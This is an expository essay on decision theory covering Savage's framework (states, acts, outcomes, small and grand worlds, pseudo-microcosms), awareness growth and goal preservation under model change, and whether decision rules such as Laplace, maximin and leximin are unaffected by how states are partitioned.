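# The Choice of State Space in Decision Theory and Its Consequences for AI Agents' Goals

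## States, acts and outcomes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. The agent is usually a person, but Leonard Savage wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that the theory might also apply to families, corporations or nations. Recent work such as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) covers both human and artificial agents.

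In Savage's formulation, a decision model has three parts. A *state* is a description of how the world might be that settles everything relevant to the decision except what the agent does. An *outcome*, which Savage called a "consequence", is what results for the agent from an act in a given state. An *act* is something the agent can choose, which the theory treats as a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

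Decision theory yields definite advice once the states and outcomes are listed, but not on how to list them. Steele and Stefánsson observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that decision theorists ordinarily take the framing of a problem as given. Yet the framing can determine which act the theory recommends. It can also change as an agent learns new distinctions or drops old ones, and it may then be unclear what pursuing the old goals would involve.

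### The omelette problem

In Savage's best-known example, a cook is finishing an omelette after someone else has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, must either go into the omelette or be wasted. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unbroken. The egg is either good or rotten, so there are three acts, two states and six outcomes. The figures in brackets are utilities, numbers that measure how much the cook values each outcome.

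| Act | Egg good (probability 0.8) | Egg rotten (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (5) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (−1) | 3.8 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (4) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (3) | 3.8 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (3.5) | five-egg omelette (4) | 3.6 |

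Savage put no numbers in his table. The probabilities, and the utilities for the bowl and the saucer, come from Briggs's *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* (2014), where the cook has only those two acts. On Briggs's scale, an extra dish to wash lowers utility by one unit, so a five-egg omelette with no saucer is worth 4. Subtracting half a unit for a wasted good egg gives 3.5.

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states. In symbols, U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The bowl has expected utility 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8, and the saucer has 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. The rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility, so with these numbers the cook may use either the bowl or the saucer. The bowl is best if the chance of a good egg is above 0.8, the saucer is best if it is between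 two-thirds and 0.8, and the bin is best if it is below two-thirds.

Savage identified an act with its row in the table, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one. Two states and six outcomes allow 6² = 36 different rows, of which the cook can perform three. The other 33 include rows that produce a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. Savage's theory requires preferences over all 36 because it derives probabilities and utilities from those preferences.

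When the table seems to leave something out, Savage expands the states to cover further uncertainty and the acts to cover later choices. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelette, Savage uses four states instead of two, combining whether the egg is rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. If a ruined omelette raises the question of what to eat instead, he replaces "break into bowl" with several plans, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

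### Preferences first, numbers afterwards

Savage started from an agent's preferences between acts and proved that, if these preferences meet certain conditions, they determine the agent's probabilities and utilities. The agent therefore does not need to report numerical utilities, which few people could do. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms has exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function over outcomes, such that the agent prefers one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

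Savage defined probability in terms of preferences between bets. Suppose the cook can bet that the egg is good or that it is rotten, and the prize is the same either way. If the cook prefers to bet that it is good, then by Savage's definition the cook considers a good egg more likely. To turn such comparisons into numerical probabilities, Savage needed events of arbitrarily small probability, which a long enough series of coin tosses can provide.

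Decision theorists also derive utilities from preferences between gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It is 0.75 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5.

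These constructions work only if the agent can compare bets that attach any outcome to any state, so the 33 impossible rows have to be included. Some critics, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, add that the derived functions need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires. The theorem establishes that the agent chooses *as if* maximising expected utility.

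The *sure-thing principle* is one of two conditions on preference that matter a good deal for the choice of states and outcomes. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage's formal postulate requires that if two acts yield the same outcomes in every state in some event, the preference between them depends only on what they yield outside that event.

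The principle is plausible only when the choice of act does not affect how likely the states are. The encyclopedia's example is a smoker who divides the states by how long he will live. Quitting changes the probabilities of those states, so the division is unsuitable. Savage's framework would require states that describe how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco.

The other condition is that preferences between outcomes should not depend on the state in which they occur. In Savage's example, a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic prefers the bathing suit, but would switch on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. This appears to violate the condition, but Savage replied that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a new racket while the others swim, rather than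 owning a bathing suit. The person's ranking of those outcomes does not change with the location of the picnic. So the condition holds only if the modeller describes outcomes fully enough, and the modeller has to judge what is enough. Baccelli and Hartmann have since proved that each of the two postulates amounts to a dominance condition (roughly, that an act at least as good in every case is at least as good overall), and that a single condition can combine them.

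### Larger and smaller worlds

Savage also used eggs to explain how one model can be a coarser version of another. In his example, exactly one of a dozen eggs is brown. A person who cares only about the brown egg needs two states, rotten and good. A model of the whole dozen has 2¹² = 4,096 states, since each egg may be rotten or good. "The brown egg is rotten" is one state in the small model but covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states in the large one, because it leaves the condition of the other eleven eggs open. A state of the small model is therefore an event in the large one, which is the decision theorists' term for any set of states.

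Savage forms the small model by neglecting distinctions between states, without discarding any states. All 4,096 possibilities remain, in two groups of 2,048. Ignoring states outright is a different operation, which he thought acceptable when the person regards them as virtually impossible.

Savage preferred to model each decision with a small world suited to it, though he set limits on how far a small world can be trusted. He thought that a larger model does no harm in principle, but he rejected the largest, the exact and entire history of the universe, as too vague to use. He believed that choosing a small world is a matter of judgement and experience, for which nobody could state complete general principles.

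Some theorists have tried to derive the states and outcomes within the theory instead of assuming them. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) note that most interesting decision problems do not come with states and outcomes already specified. Their agent chooses between something like short computer programs, written in a language of tests and actions. They prove that preferences over these programs that meet certain conditions yield a set of states and a set of outcomes, along with probabilities and utilities. The states and outcomes are then subjective, like the agent's beliefs and tastes. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) develops the idea using the instruction to make the minimum wage $15. Everyone agrees that the result is a world in which the minimum wage is $15, but people may disagree about everything else in that world, and so about which function from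 states to states the instruction names.

### Four kinds of change

People who discuss changes to a decision model often run together four quite different things.

*Rewording* changes only the description. Suppose a café sells coffee for £3, with 25p off for customers who bring a cup. It could instead charge £2.75 and add 25p for a disposable cup. Every customer pays the same either way, so in Savage's framework the purchase is the same function from states to outcomes, and the model does not change. People do respond to wording, however, most famously in the disease problem, where their choices shift depending on whether the same results are described as lives saved or lives lost.

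*Refining* splits states or outcomes into finer ones, and *coarsening* merges them. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone deciding whether to go to the cinema without knowing what is on. The film may be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. The filmgoer, whose French and German are poor, then realises that the difficulty of the dialogue also matters. This refines the four possibilities into eight by splitting each in two, without adding any that the original four didn't cover.

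A refinement can still change a decision. Briggs splits the omelette's two states according to whether a pizzeria is open, so the cook can now plan to use the bowl and order pizza if the omelette fails. The probability of a rotten egg and an open pizzeria is 0.15, and that of a rotten egg and a closed one is 0.05. If pizza is worth 2 and no food is worth −2, the plan has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × (−2) = 4.2, while using the saucer stays at 3.8. The bowl and the saucer tied before the split because "no omelette" had a single utility of −1, whether the cook ended up with pizza or nothing to eat.

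The filmgoer would be *adding a possibility never considered* if they started again from the original four possibilities, which had seemed to cover every case, and realised that the film might be a drama. A refinement can simply divide the probability of a French thriller between easy and difficult French thrillers, whereas dramas can get some probability only if at least one of the original possibilities loses some. Philosophers call coming to consider a missing possibility *awareness growth*, and many also use the term for noticing new distinctions.

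The line between refining a model and adding to it is sometimes unclear. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who is considering whether to release a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and who later realizes that the moth could become a pest. She has refined her model if she had never distinguished harmless moths from harmful ones, but she has added to it if she had tacitly assumed that the moth would be harmless. The two cases differ only in her earlier state of mind, and she may not be able to say what it was.

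*Replacing the model* means dividing the world along different lines. Before Christmas, a young child divides the possibilities by whether Father Christmas has put her on his good list. Later she learns that her parents buy the presents, and her new model divides the possibilities by what her parents have noticed, what they can afford and what the shops have in stock. However finely she divides them, none of the resulting states is the state of being on the list. Steele and Stefánsson mention a scientific example, Einstein's account of space and time, before which people had no access to the idea that space might be curved.

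In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the same philosophers go further and argue that all awareness growth is best understood as replacing one space of possibilities with another, since the agent's understanding of the old propositions may change too. That may be right as a formal account, but the two cases still differ in practice. The filmgoer can get the old table back by ignoring how hard the dialogue is, but the child cannot recover hers from the new model by ignoring anything.

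### What it would take to keep a goal

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* distinguishes the epistemic component of decisions, which covers beliefs about the world, from the axiological component, which covers judgements of worth. In a Savage-style model, the goal is the utility function over outcomes, so it belongs to the axiological component. An agent keeps its goal through a change of model if it revises its lists of states, acts and outcomes without changing its judgements of worth, which is harder for some changes than for others.

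An agent must give an outcome the same utility however it is worded. If a customer buys coffee under one sign but walks away from another that states the same price in different words, either the customer's preferences depend on the wording or the customer cares about something missing from the list of outcomes, such as the feeling of being charged a penalty.

An outcome's value only partly determines the values of the finer outcomes it is split into. A natural condition is that the old value should equal the probability-weighted average of the new ones. Suppose the filmgoer gave a French thriller 6, and easy and difficult dialogue are equally likely. Values of 7 for easy dialogue and 5 for difficult dialogue satisfy the condition, but so do 10 and 2. The original goal is compatible with both pairs, although they reflect very different attitudes to difficult French. The average also depends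 on the probabilities, so a coarse goal can appear to change when only a belief has changed.

When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it can keep its ranking of everything it had already ranked. The economists Karni and Vierø include a similar requirement in their model of growing awareness, in which preferences conditional on the old states do not change. But the filmgoer's ranking of thrillers and comedies does not determine where dramas belong. An agent can keep all its old preferences wherever it ranks the new outcome, so by this test each of the resulting goals continues the old one equally well.

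When an agent replaces its model of the world, the new model may contain none of the outcomes the agent used to rank. The child wanted to stay on the good list. Now she might want to please her parents, behave well, or get presents, which she had no need to tell apart while she believed in the list. To say that one of these was her goal all along, someone has to translate the old model into the new one and justify choosing that translation over the others. Her old utility function is no basis for that choice, because it ranked only outcomes in a world with a list.

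## Savage's small worlds inside the grand world

The child cannot use her new model to check the old one, because neither is a coarser version of the other. Savage studied an easier case, in which a simple model is a coarser version of a detailed one and the agent has the same preferences in both. He found that even then the simple model can misrepresent what the agent believes.

### Looking before leaping

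Savage contrasted "Look before you leap", which he took to mean making a plan that covers everything that might happen, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which means leaving each decision until it comes up. In his theory, he followed the first proverb and treated a chain of decisions as the choice of a single plan. He saw the same attitude in the statisticians of his day, who wanted researchers to choose an experiment's design and the analysis of its data together, before gathering any data.

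To follow the first proverb to its limit, a person would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, down to the smallest detail, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do anything remotely like it, not because the person might later regret her plan. He thought that even planning a picnic or playing chess this way is beyond human powers, however narrowly one limits the states and the acts.

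In practice people take up one fairly simple problem at a time and plan ahead only within that problem. Savage called the model of such a problem a *small world*. The *grand world* would model a single decision about how to live one's whole life, and would include everything the person cares about. Savage said that he discussed the grand world "tongue in cheek", but he needed it because his case for the theory's realism depended on the idea that some everyday decisions work like the lifelong decision on a smaller scale. He wanted to know which ones do.

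### Jones and the two cars

In Savage's example, Jones can buy either a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats his enjoyment of each option as certain, but it depends on things he does not know. The convertible is more fragile, which he will mind less if he can arrange a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic. If a family illness causes a financial emergency, he will wish he had kept the money. If prices rise steeply, he will be glad to have bought a car, or almost any other durable good.

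So having the convertible, which looks like an outcome, is a gamble. Savage concluded that the outcomes in everyday decision models are typically acts with uncertain outcomes of their own. He doubted that anyone could come close to describing an outcome with no uncertainty.

Savage then gave Jones a choice between lottery tickets, each of which wins the sedan, the convertible, $1,000 or nothing. A state of this small world specifies what each ticket wins, so with two tickets there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. An act assigns one of the four outcomes to each state, which makes 4¹⁶ acts, or about 4.3 billion. Jones can perform only two of them. Even winning nothing is an uncertain outcome, because Jones still faces the same possible illness and inflation as before.

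Jones can spend $1,000 in many ways, so one might object that the money is an opportunity to choose among acts. Savage agreed that this was nearer the truth, but he thought the best of those acts could stand in for the whole set, at least in a first analysis.

### How the construction works

By this point in his book Savage has replaced outcomes with their utilities. A grand-world act f therefore assigns a number to each grand-world state, and its value is the expected number, E(f), which he calculates with the grand-world probabilities P. He builds a small world in two steps:

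- He sorts the grand-world states into groups, and each group becomes one small-world state.
- He picks a finite set of grand-world acts, and each of them becomes one small-world outcome.

A small-world act assigns one of these outcomes to each small-world state. Each small-world state is a group of grand-world states, and each outcome is itself a grand-world act. The small-world act therefore yields whatever the outcome assigned to the group containing the true grand-world state yields in that state. This means that every small-world act corresponds to exactly one grand-world act.

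Drechsler's *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (2012) explains the construction with a refined omelette problem from Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986). The cook has a guest who can tell whether eggs are less than 36 hours old, and omelettes made only from eggs this fresh count as "Nero Wolfe" omelettes. The original state "good" now covers two states, "good and fresh" and "good and stale". "Six-egg omelette", originally an outcome, now behaves like an act that yields a Nero Wolfe omelette if the egg is fresh and an ordinary one if it is stale. This refined table is still far from the grand world, which would have to settle everything else the cook cares about.

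Savage also stipulates that the person prefers one small-world act to another exactly when she prefers the grand-world act corresponding to the first over the one corresponding to the second. Her small-world preferences are therefore correct. Real people have no grand-world preferences to copy, so their small-world preferences are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Which postulates carry over

Savage's representation theorem rests on seven postulates, P1 to P7. He assumed that the person satisfies them all in the grand world and asked which of them she must then satisfy in the small one. She automatically satisfies three:

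- P1 requires her preferences to rank all the acts consistently. Small-world acts correspond to grand-world acts, which she has already ranked.
- P2 is the sure-thing principle. An event in the small world is also an event in the grand world, where the principle holds.
- P7 extends the sure-thing principle to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, and the small world has only finitely many outcomes.

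The other four can fail. P3 requires that preferences between outcomes not depend on the state. It fails in the picnic example if the outcomes are just the bathing suit and the tennis racket. When Savage described those outcomes more fully, he in effect replaced that small world with a better one.

P4 requires that changing the prize does not change which event a person would rather bet on. If the small world has only two outcomes, P4 holds automatically, because one of them must be the prize and the other what the loser gets. With three or more, it can fail. P5 requires only that she is not indifferent between all the outcomes.

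Savage's postulate P6 requires that we can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a given preference. A small world needs infinitely many states to satisfy P6. The grand world may have many such events, but a modeller who merges its states into a few large groups will lose them.

Savage thought one could repair most small worlds by making them somewhat larger, for example by adding a long series of coin tosses. A small world that satisfies all seven postulates is at least a *pseudo-microcosm*. It is a *microcosm* only if the probability of every event and the utilities also match those in the grand world.

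### The probabilities that bets reveal

Suppose that g and h are two small-world outcomes and that the person prefers h. A bet on an event B gives her h if B happens and g if it does not. The bet is worth

E(g) + E(h − g | B) P(B).

This is the value of having g in every state, plus the extra she gains from having h instead whenever B happens. E(h − g | B) is the average advantage of h over g within B. Since E(g) is the same for every bet, she prefers to bet on the event with the larger second term. Dividing that term by its value for a bet that she is certain to win gives Savage's formula:

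Q(B) = E(h − g | B) P(B) / E(h − g).

Q is the probability function that her bets reveal. P(B) measures how likely she thinks B is, while Q(B) is the share of h's total expected advantage that comes from B. The two are equal only if h's average advantage within B is the same as its overall average.

In a pseudo-microcosm, every pair of outcomes that differ in value gives the same Q. This is because under P4 the ranking of events doesn't depend on the prizes, and P6 ensures there are enough events that only one probability function fits the ranking. The grand-world value of a small-world act then equals the Q-weighted average of E(k) over the outcomes k that the act might produce, so E(k) serves as the small-world utility of k. Although a pseudo-microcosm's probabilities may differ from the grand world's, its utilities therefore always match, a result that Savage found "somewhat surprising".

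### A bet on inflation

Suppose a person thinks high and low inflation are equally likely. She can bet on either one to win a cash prize, which is worth 4 to her if inflation is high and 12 if it is low, because money buys more when inflation is low. Losing is worth 0. A bet on high inflation has an expected value of ½ × 4 = 2, and a bet on low inflation has an expected value of ½ × 12 = 6. The prize is worth 8 on average, so Q(high) = 2/8 = 1/4. She bets as if low inflation were three times as likely as high, although she believes they are equally likely.

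Two states are too few to satisfy P6, but adding an infinite sequence of coin tosses fixes this if the tosses are independent of inflation and of the prize's worth. If cash and nothing are the only outcomes, this enlarged small world satisfies all seven postulates. It is a pseudo-microcosm, and in it the person is indifferent between betting on high inflation and betting on two heads in a row, because each bet is worth 2. An observer who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she considers high inflation as likely as two heads in a row, but she actually considers it as likely as heads on a single toss.

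This does no harm inside the small world. A probability of 1/4 and a utility of 8 give the bet on high inflation a value of 2, which is correct. Errors arise when someone combines numbers from different sources. Suppose a financial adviser works out from her bets that the prize has a utility of 8, and then asks her directly how likely high inflation is. He would value both bets at 4 and tell her that they are equally good, although one is worth three times as much as the other.

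Whether simplifying a model distorts the agent's beliefs or her goal is partly a matter of convention. Savage's representation gives the cash prize a single utility, so the difference in what the money buys in each state has to show up in the probabilities. One could describe the same bets with equal probabilities and a utility for the prize of 4 in one state and 12 in the other. Her preferences between the bets depend only on the products of probability and utility, 2 and 6, and do not determine how to split each product into a belief and a value.

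Savage's own example is more abstract. The grand-world states are the points of a unit square, and the probability of any region is its area. The small-world states are the vertical lines. The outcomes are zero and several multiples of a positive function h, which may vary across the square. Suppose that h equals 2x, where x is the distance from the left-hand side. The left half of the square has a probability of 1/2, but the probability inferred from the person's bets is only 1/4, because h is small there. Since every prize is a multiple of h, bets for different prizes all imply the same probability, and the person's betting does not reveal the discrepancy.

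### Prizes that imply different probabilities

If the prizes are not multiples of one function, the bets can contradict one another. Suppose the person can also win a gold coin, which holds its value better than money when inflation is high. The coin is worth 6 if inflation is high and 2 if it is low. The table adds a smaller gold coin and a theatre ticket that she would enjoy equally in either case.

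| Prize | Worth if inflation high | Worth if inflation low | Value of bet on high | Value of bet on low | Implied probability of high inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1/4 |
| Gold coin | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Smaller gold coin | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3/4 |
| Theatre ticket | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

She prefers to bet on low inflation when the prize is cash and on high inflation when it is the gold coin. This violates P4, so no single probability of high inflation fits all her bets. But her belief about inflation never changes, and she values each bet correctly.

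With the first gold coin, her preferences also violate P3. She prefers the cash overall because it is worth 8 on average and the coin is worth 4, but she would prefer the coin if she knew that inflation was high. With the coin as g and the cash as h, the formula gives high inflation a "probability" of −1/4. The smaller coin is worth less than the cash in both states, so with that coin her preferences violate only P4.

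A two-state model can also hide a conflict between the probabilities that different prizes imply. A prize worth 4 if inflation is high and 6 if it is low implies a probability of 2/5 for high inflation, whereas cash implies 1/4. Both are below a half, so she would rather bet on low inflation with either prize, and P4 seems to hold. The conflict shows up when the model includes the coin tosses. The probability of exactly one head in three tosses is 3/8, which lies between 1/4 and 2/5. She would therefore rather bet on that event than on high inflation if the prize is cash, but she would rather bet on high inflation if it is the other prize.

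*State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) works out what remains of the theory without P4. The person still behaves as if she adds up a number for each state, such as 2 and 6 for the cash, or 1.5 and 0.5 for the smaller coin. But these numbers no longer separate into a probability and a utility that is the same in every state. The paper also shows that she can still update on new information, even though the theory gives her no prior probabilities to update.

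### Savage's condition for a microcosm

Savage's condition for a true microcosm is that

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

for every pair of small-world outcomes f and f′ and every small-world event B with positive probability. In words, the average advantage of one outcome over another must be the same whichever small-world event happens. Cash violates the condition, because its advantage over nothing averages 4 if inflation is high and 12 if it is low. The theatre ticket satisfies it. In a pseudo-microcosm, it is enough to check a single pair of outcomes that differ in value.

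Lotteries are the clearest case where the condition seems to hold. Savage wrote that, for an ordinary person, the numbers drawn from the drum have no bearing on life except through the rules of the lottery. A car is worth the same to Jones whether ticket 17 or ticket 18 wins, unless he or someone he knows holds one of them. More precisely, the draw is statistically independent of everything that affects the value of the prizes. Inflation and cash don't meet this condition, because inflation affects what cash is worth.

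Outside such cases the condition is hard to apply. Checking it means comparing what the outcomes are worth in the grand world, and Savage admitted that nobody could do so "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He found some consolation in the fact that a small world that satisfies the postulates is a microcosm if it has two outcomes that differ in value and are each worth the same in every grand-world state. A person can then check the postulates without knowing much about the grand world.

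But this moves the difficulty to finding the two outcomes. The theatre ticket seems to qualify only because, by stipulation, she would enjoy it equally in either case. A real ticket is worth less to someone who falls ill, or who has to take a second job because of rising prices. One could instead split "cash" into finer outcomes, such as cash with the buying power it has when inflation is low. The theory would then need her preferences over bets that pay such cash when inflation is high, which is impossible. A conversation with the statistician Francesco Brambilla persuaded Savage, reluctantly, that using the idea of a grand-world outcome at all means taking the grand world seriously.

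Savage felt that people would seldom mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm, but he acknowledged that his inability to define a usable test was a reason for caution. The inflation example suggests that he was too optimistic, because it requires only a prize whose worth depends on the event at stake, and many real decisions involve such prizes. For example, money is worth more to a person after losing a job, and an umbrella is worth more in the rain.

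### Small worlds as arguments

One response is to give up the idea that a small world must be judged against a grand one. Shafer emphasises that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. On his account, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares a person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be cogent, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better.

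Shafer was also responding to experiments in which people often violated Savage's postulates. Many theorists considered the experiments irrelevant because Savage was describing how people ought to choose. Shafer replied that the argument for following the postulates relies on assumptions the experiments had refuted. According to Drechsler, he called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and pointed out that nobody can verify whether small-world probabilities agree with it.

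This view fits Savage's own sense of where the theory is safe to use. His best case was a lottery, where the comparison with a gambler is almost exact. The view also simply explains what goes wrong with the inflation bets. A gambler's chips are worth the same whichever number comes up, but the value of the person's cash depends on inflation, so the analogy fails. She can notice this without surveying everything she cares about.

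Shafer's view gives the postulates less authority over people's choices. If an analysis is only an argument, someone who violates the postulates may have found the comparison with a game of chance unhelpful, and the theory alone does not show that she made a mistake. Shafer also needs some account of when the analogy is close enough. An obvious answer is that the value of the prizes should not depend on the event, but that is an informal version of Savage's microcosm condition. Shafer can treat it as one consideration to argue about, while Savage needed it to hold exactly.

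### Would the preference survive?

In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce proposed that a person's small-world preference should be judged by whether she would still hold it in the grand world. This addresses a gap in Savage's construction, which assigns the person's grand-world preferences to the small world. An actual person starts with the small world and may form a preference there that she would give up if she thought about the matter in full detail.

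Kim (2012) defines two tests of this kind in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*. A model has *weak refinement stability* if the person's preferences stay the same however she refines the states and outcomes. It has *strong refinement stability* if her probabilities and utilities also carry over, so that each coarse state has the same probability as the finer states it covers, and each coarse outcome has the expected utility of the finer outcomes it might lead to. The strong test applies to every refinement the condition that Savage applied to the grand world. The inflation bettor fails the strong test, but she passes the weak one if her preferences really are the ones she would have in the grand world.

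Kim gives the example of Carl, who can spend a small inheritance on snorkelling in the Maldives or invest it in the hope of making enough to climb Everest. His first model has two states, one where the investment succeeds and one where it fails, and he prefers to invest. Then he asks whether he would reach the summit, which depends on the weather. "Trip to Everest" was an outcome in the first model, but now it is an act that leads to the summit in good weather and a failed climb in bad weather. If Carl realises that he really wants to reach the summit, and that a failed climb would be worse than staying at home, he may switch to the Maldives.

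Another refinement might change Carl's mind by changing his beliefs. If he considers how the stock market could affect the investment and he is pessimistic about the market, he may become less confident that the investment will work. Kim argues that this refining has no natural end, because there will always be something else, such as frostbite or a future need for the money, that is correlated with the states Carl has considered or that bears on something he values. So no model that a human can grasp is fully stable. A complete model would be stable, but nobody can have preferences about states too complex to comprehend, just as nobody can say which of two inaudible sounds is more pleasant.

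The argument is more convincing for the strong test than for the weak one. Almost any new consideration could shift a probability or a utility slightly, but a preference reverses only if the shifts outweigh the difference between the options. If Carl strongly preferred investing, many refinements would not change his choice. Some details do not matter at all, such as the colour of a coin he is about to bet on, which is Kim's own example. So Carl can still use Joyce's standard as a guide even though he can never carry out the full test. He can try the refinements that seem most likely to change his mind, and be more confident in his preference if it stays the same.

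Joyce also required a decision theory to work for the decisions people actually face. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) describes his objection that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, does not apply to small-world decisions. The paper proposes a variant intended to meet Joyce's requirement. It uses causal models, which represent what would follow from intervening on one part of a system.

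### Keeping the theory in small worlds

The economist Ken Binmore takes a third position, that the theory applies only in small worlds. Kim mentions Binmore's term "Bayesianite" for someone who also accepts that small worlds cannot capture everything relevant. Binmore argues against the view, widespread among economists, that it is always rational to assign probabilities to everything and revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

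Binmore writes that Savage considered it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. The words are Savage's, but he used them more narrowly. He called it utterly ridiculous to demand that a person plan her whole life at once. He then said that the "Look before you leap" principle is preposterous "if carried to extremes", and in the same sentence defended it as the proper subject of his book. He was making a point about what human beings can manage, not rejecting every application beyond a small world.

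The passage gives Binmore some support, since Savage thought that people can apply the principle only by artificially confining their attention. But in his later construction, Savage assumes that the theory holds in the grand world, then asks whether a small world can reproduce its results. He thinks the theory holds in the grand world in principle, but people can use it only in small worlds, where it may mislead them. Binmore instead treats small worlds as the setting where the theory properly applies.

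Savage and Binmore also mean somewhat different things by "small". Savage calls a world small compared with another that draws more distinctions. For Binmore, a world is small if the person can work out in advance what she would believe after any evidence she might receive. She starts with gut feelings about each possible body of evidence and adjusts them until they are consistent, which gives her her initial probabilities. In a large world she cannot do this, partly because she may meet possibilities she never considered. Drechsler notes that Binmore's example of a large world is financial economics.

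Drechsler distinguishes three situations in which a small-world table is unavailable. In the first, the person cannot settle on a single probability for each state. In the second, she cannot say which outcome an act would have in a given state. In the third, her list of states may be incomplete. Savage proposed splitting the states to solve the second problem, but Drechsler argues that this does not always work. A head of government considering a military strike might face all three problems at once.

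Binmore's restriction is sensible where a person cannot foresee the possibilities, but it does not deal with pseudo-microcosms. The model with two levels of inflation, a series of coin tosses and a cash prize is about as simple as a model that satisfies Savage's postulates can be. The person can work out every bet in advance and her preferences are perfectly consistent, yet her bets still imply a probability of 1/4 for high inflation. Binmore could reply that a subjective probability only describes how someone bets and need not match anything else. The 1/4 would then describe only her bets for cash, because if the prize were a gold coin, the same person with the same opinion about inflation would have a probability of 3/4.

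## Which decision rules survive splitting and merging of states

In the large worlds that worry Binmore, a person may have no probabilities. She can still choose by one of several rules, but some of them recommend something different when a modeller splits one state into two. Some rules that do use probabilities recommend something different when a modeller merges two outcomes into one. A rule is *partition invariant* if what it recommends does not depend on how the modeller divides the possibilities.

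### Equal chances for every listed state

Laplace's rule gives every listed state the same probability and then maximises expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, tests it on two options:

| Option | Utility in first state | Utility in second state | Expected utility, two states | Expected utility, second state split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
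| 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

With two states, each has a probability of 1/2 and option 1 is better. Now suppose the modeller splits the second state according to whether a coin in another city lands heads, which makes no difference to either option. Each of the three states now has a probability of 1/3. The first state's probability has therefore dropped, and option 2 is better, although the agent has learned nothing.

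The mathematician John Milnor studied rules of this kind by asking which axioms they satisfy, first in *Games Against Nature* (1951) and then in a 1954 chapter with the same title. One of his axioms, "column duplication", requires that adding a copy of a state already in the table should not change the ranking of the options. The classical rules divide as follows:

| Rule | What it compares | Meets Milnor's requirement? |
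|---|---|---|
| Maximin | each option's worst outcome | yes |
| Hurwicz | a weighted average of each option's worst and best outcomes | yes |
| Minimax regret | each option's largest shortfall from the best option in the same state | yes |
| Leximin | the worst outcomes, then the second worst if those tie, and so on | no |
| Laplace | the plain average of each option's outcomes | no |

Maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret do not depend on how many states share an outcome. All three rank option 1 higher in Gustafsson's example, both before and after the split. Leximin's ranking can change when a state is duplicated. If option A yields 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and option B yields 1 in the first and 2 in the second, leximin ranks them equally. If the modeller duplicates the second state, A yields 2, 1, 1 and B yields 1, 2, 2. The worst outcomes still tie, but leximin now ranks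 B higher because its second-worst outcome is better.

Binmore considers Milnor's requirement indispensable, and rejects Laplace's rule for violating it. Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, because every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities violates it too. His proof uses three options in a table whose second and third states are duplicates as far as a and b are concerned:

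| Option | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Before the split, a yields 2 and 1 while b yields 1 and 2. The agent has no reason to think either state more probable, so she should be indifferent between them.
2. By Milnor's requirement, she should still be indifferent after the split.
3. Options b and c differ only in that the first and third states have swapped outcomes, so she should be indifferent between those as well.
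4. If adding an option to the menu does not affect how she ranks the others, and indifference is transitive, she must be indifferent between a and c.

But c is never worse than a, and it is better in the second state. The principle that she should then prefer c is called strong dominance. Maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret all violate it here, since they rank a and c equally.

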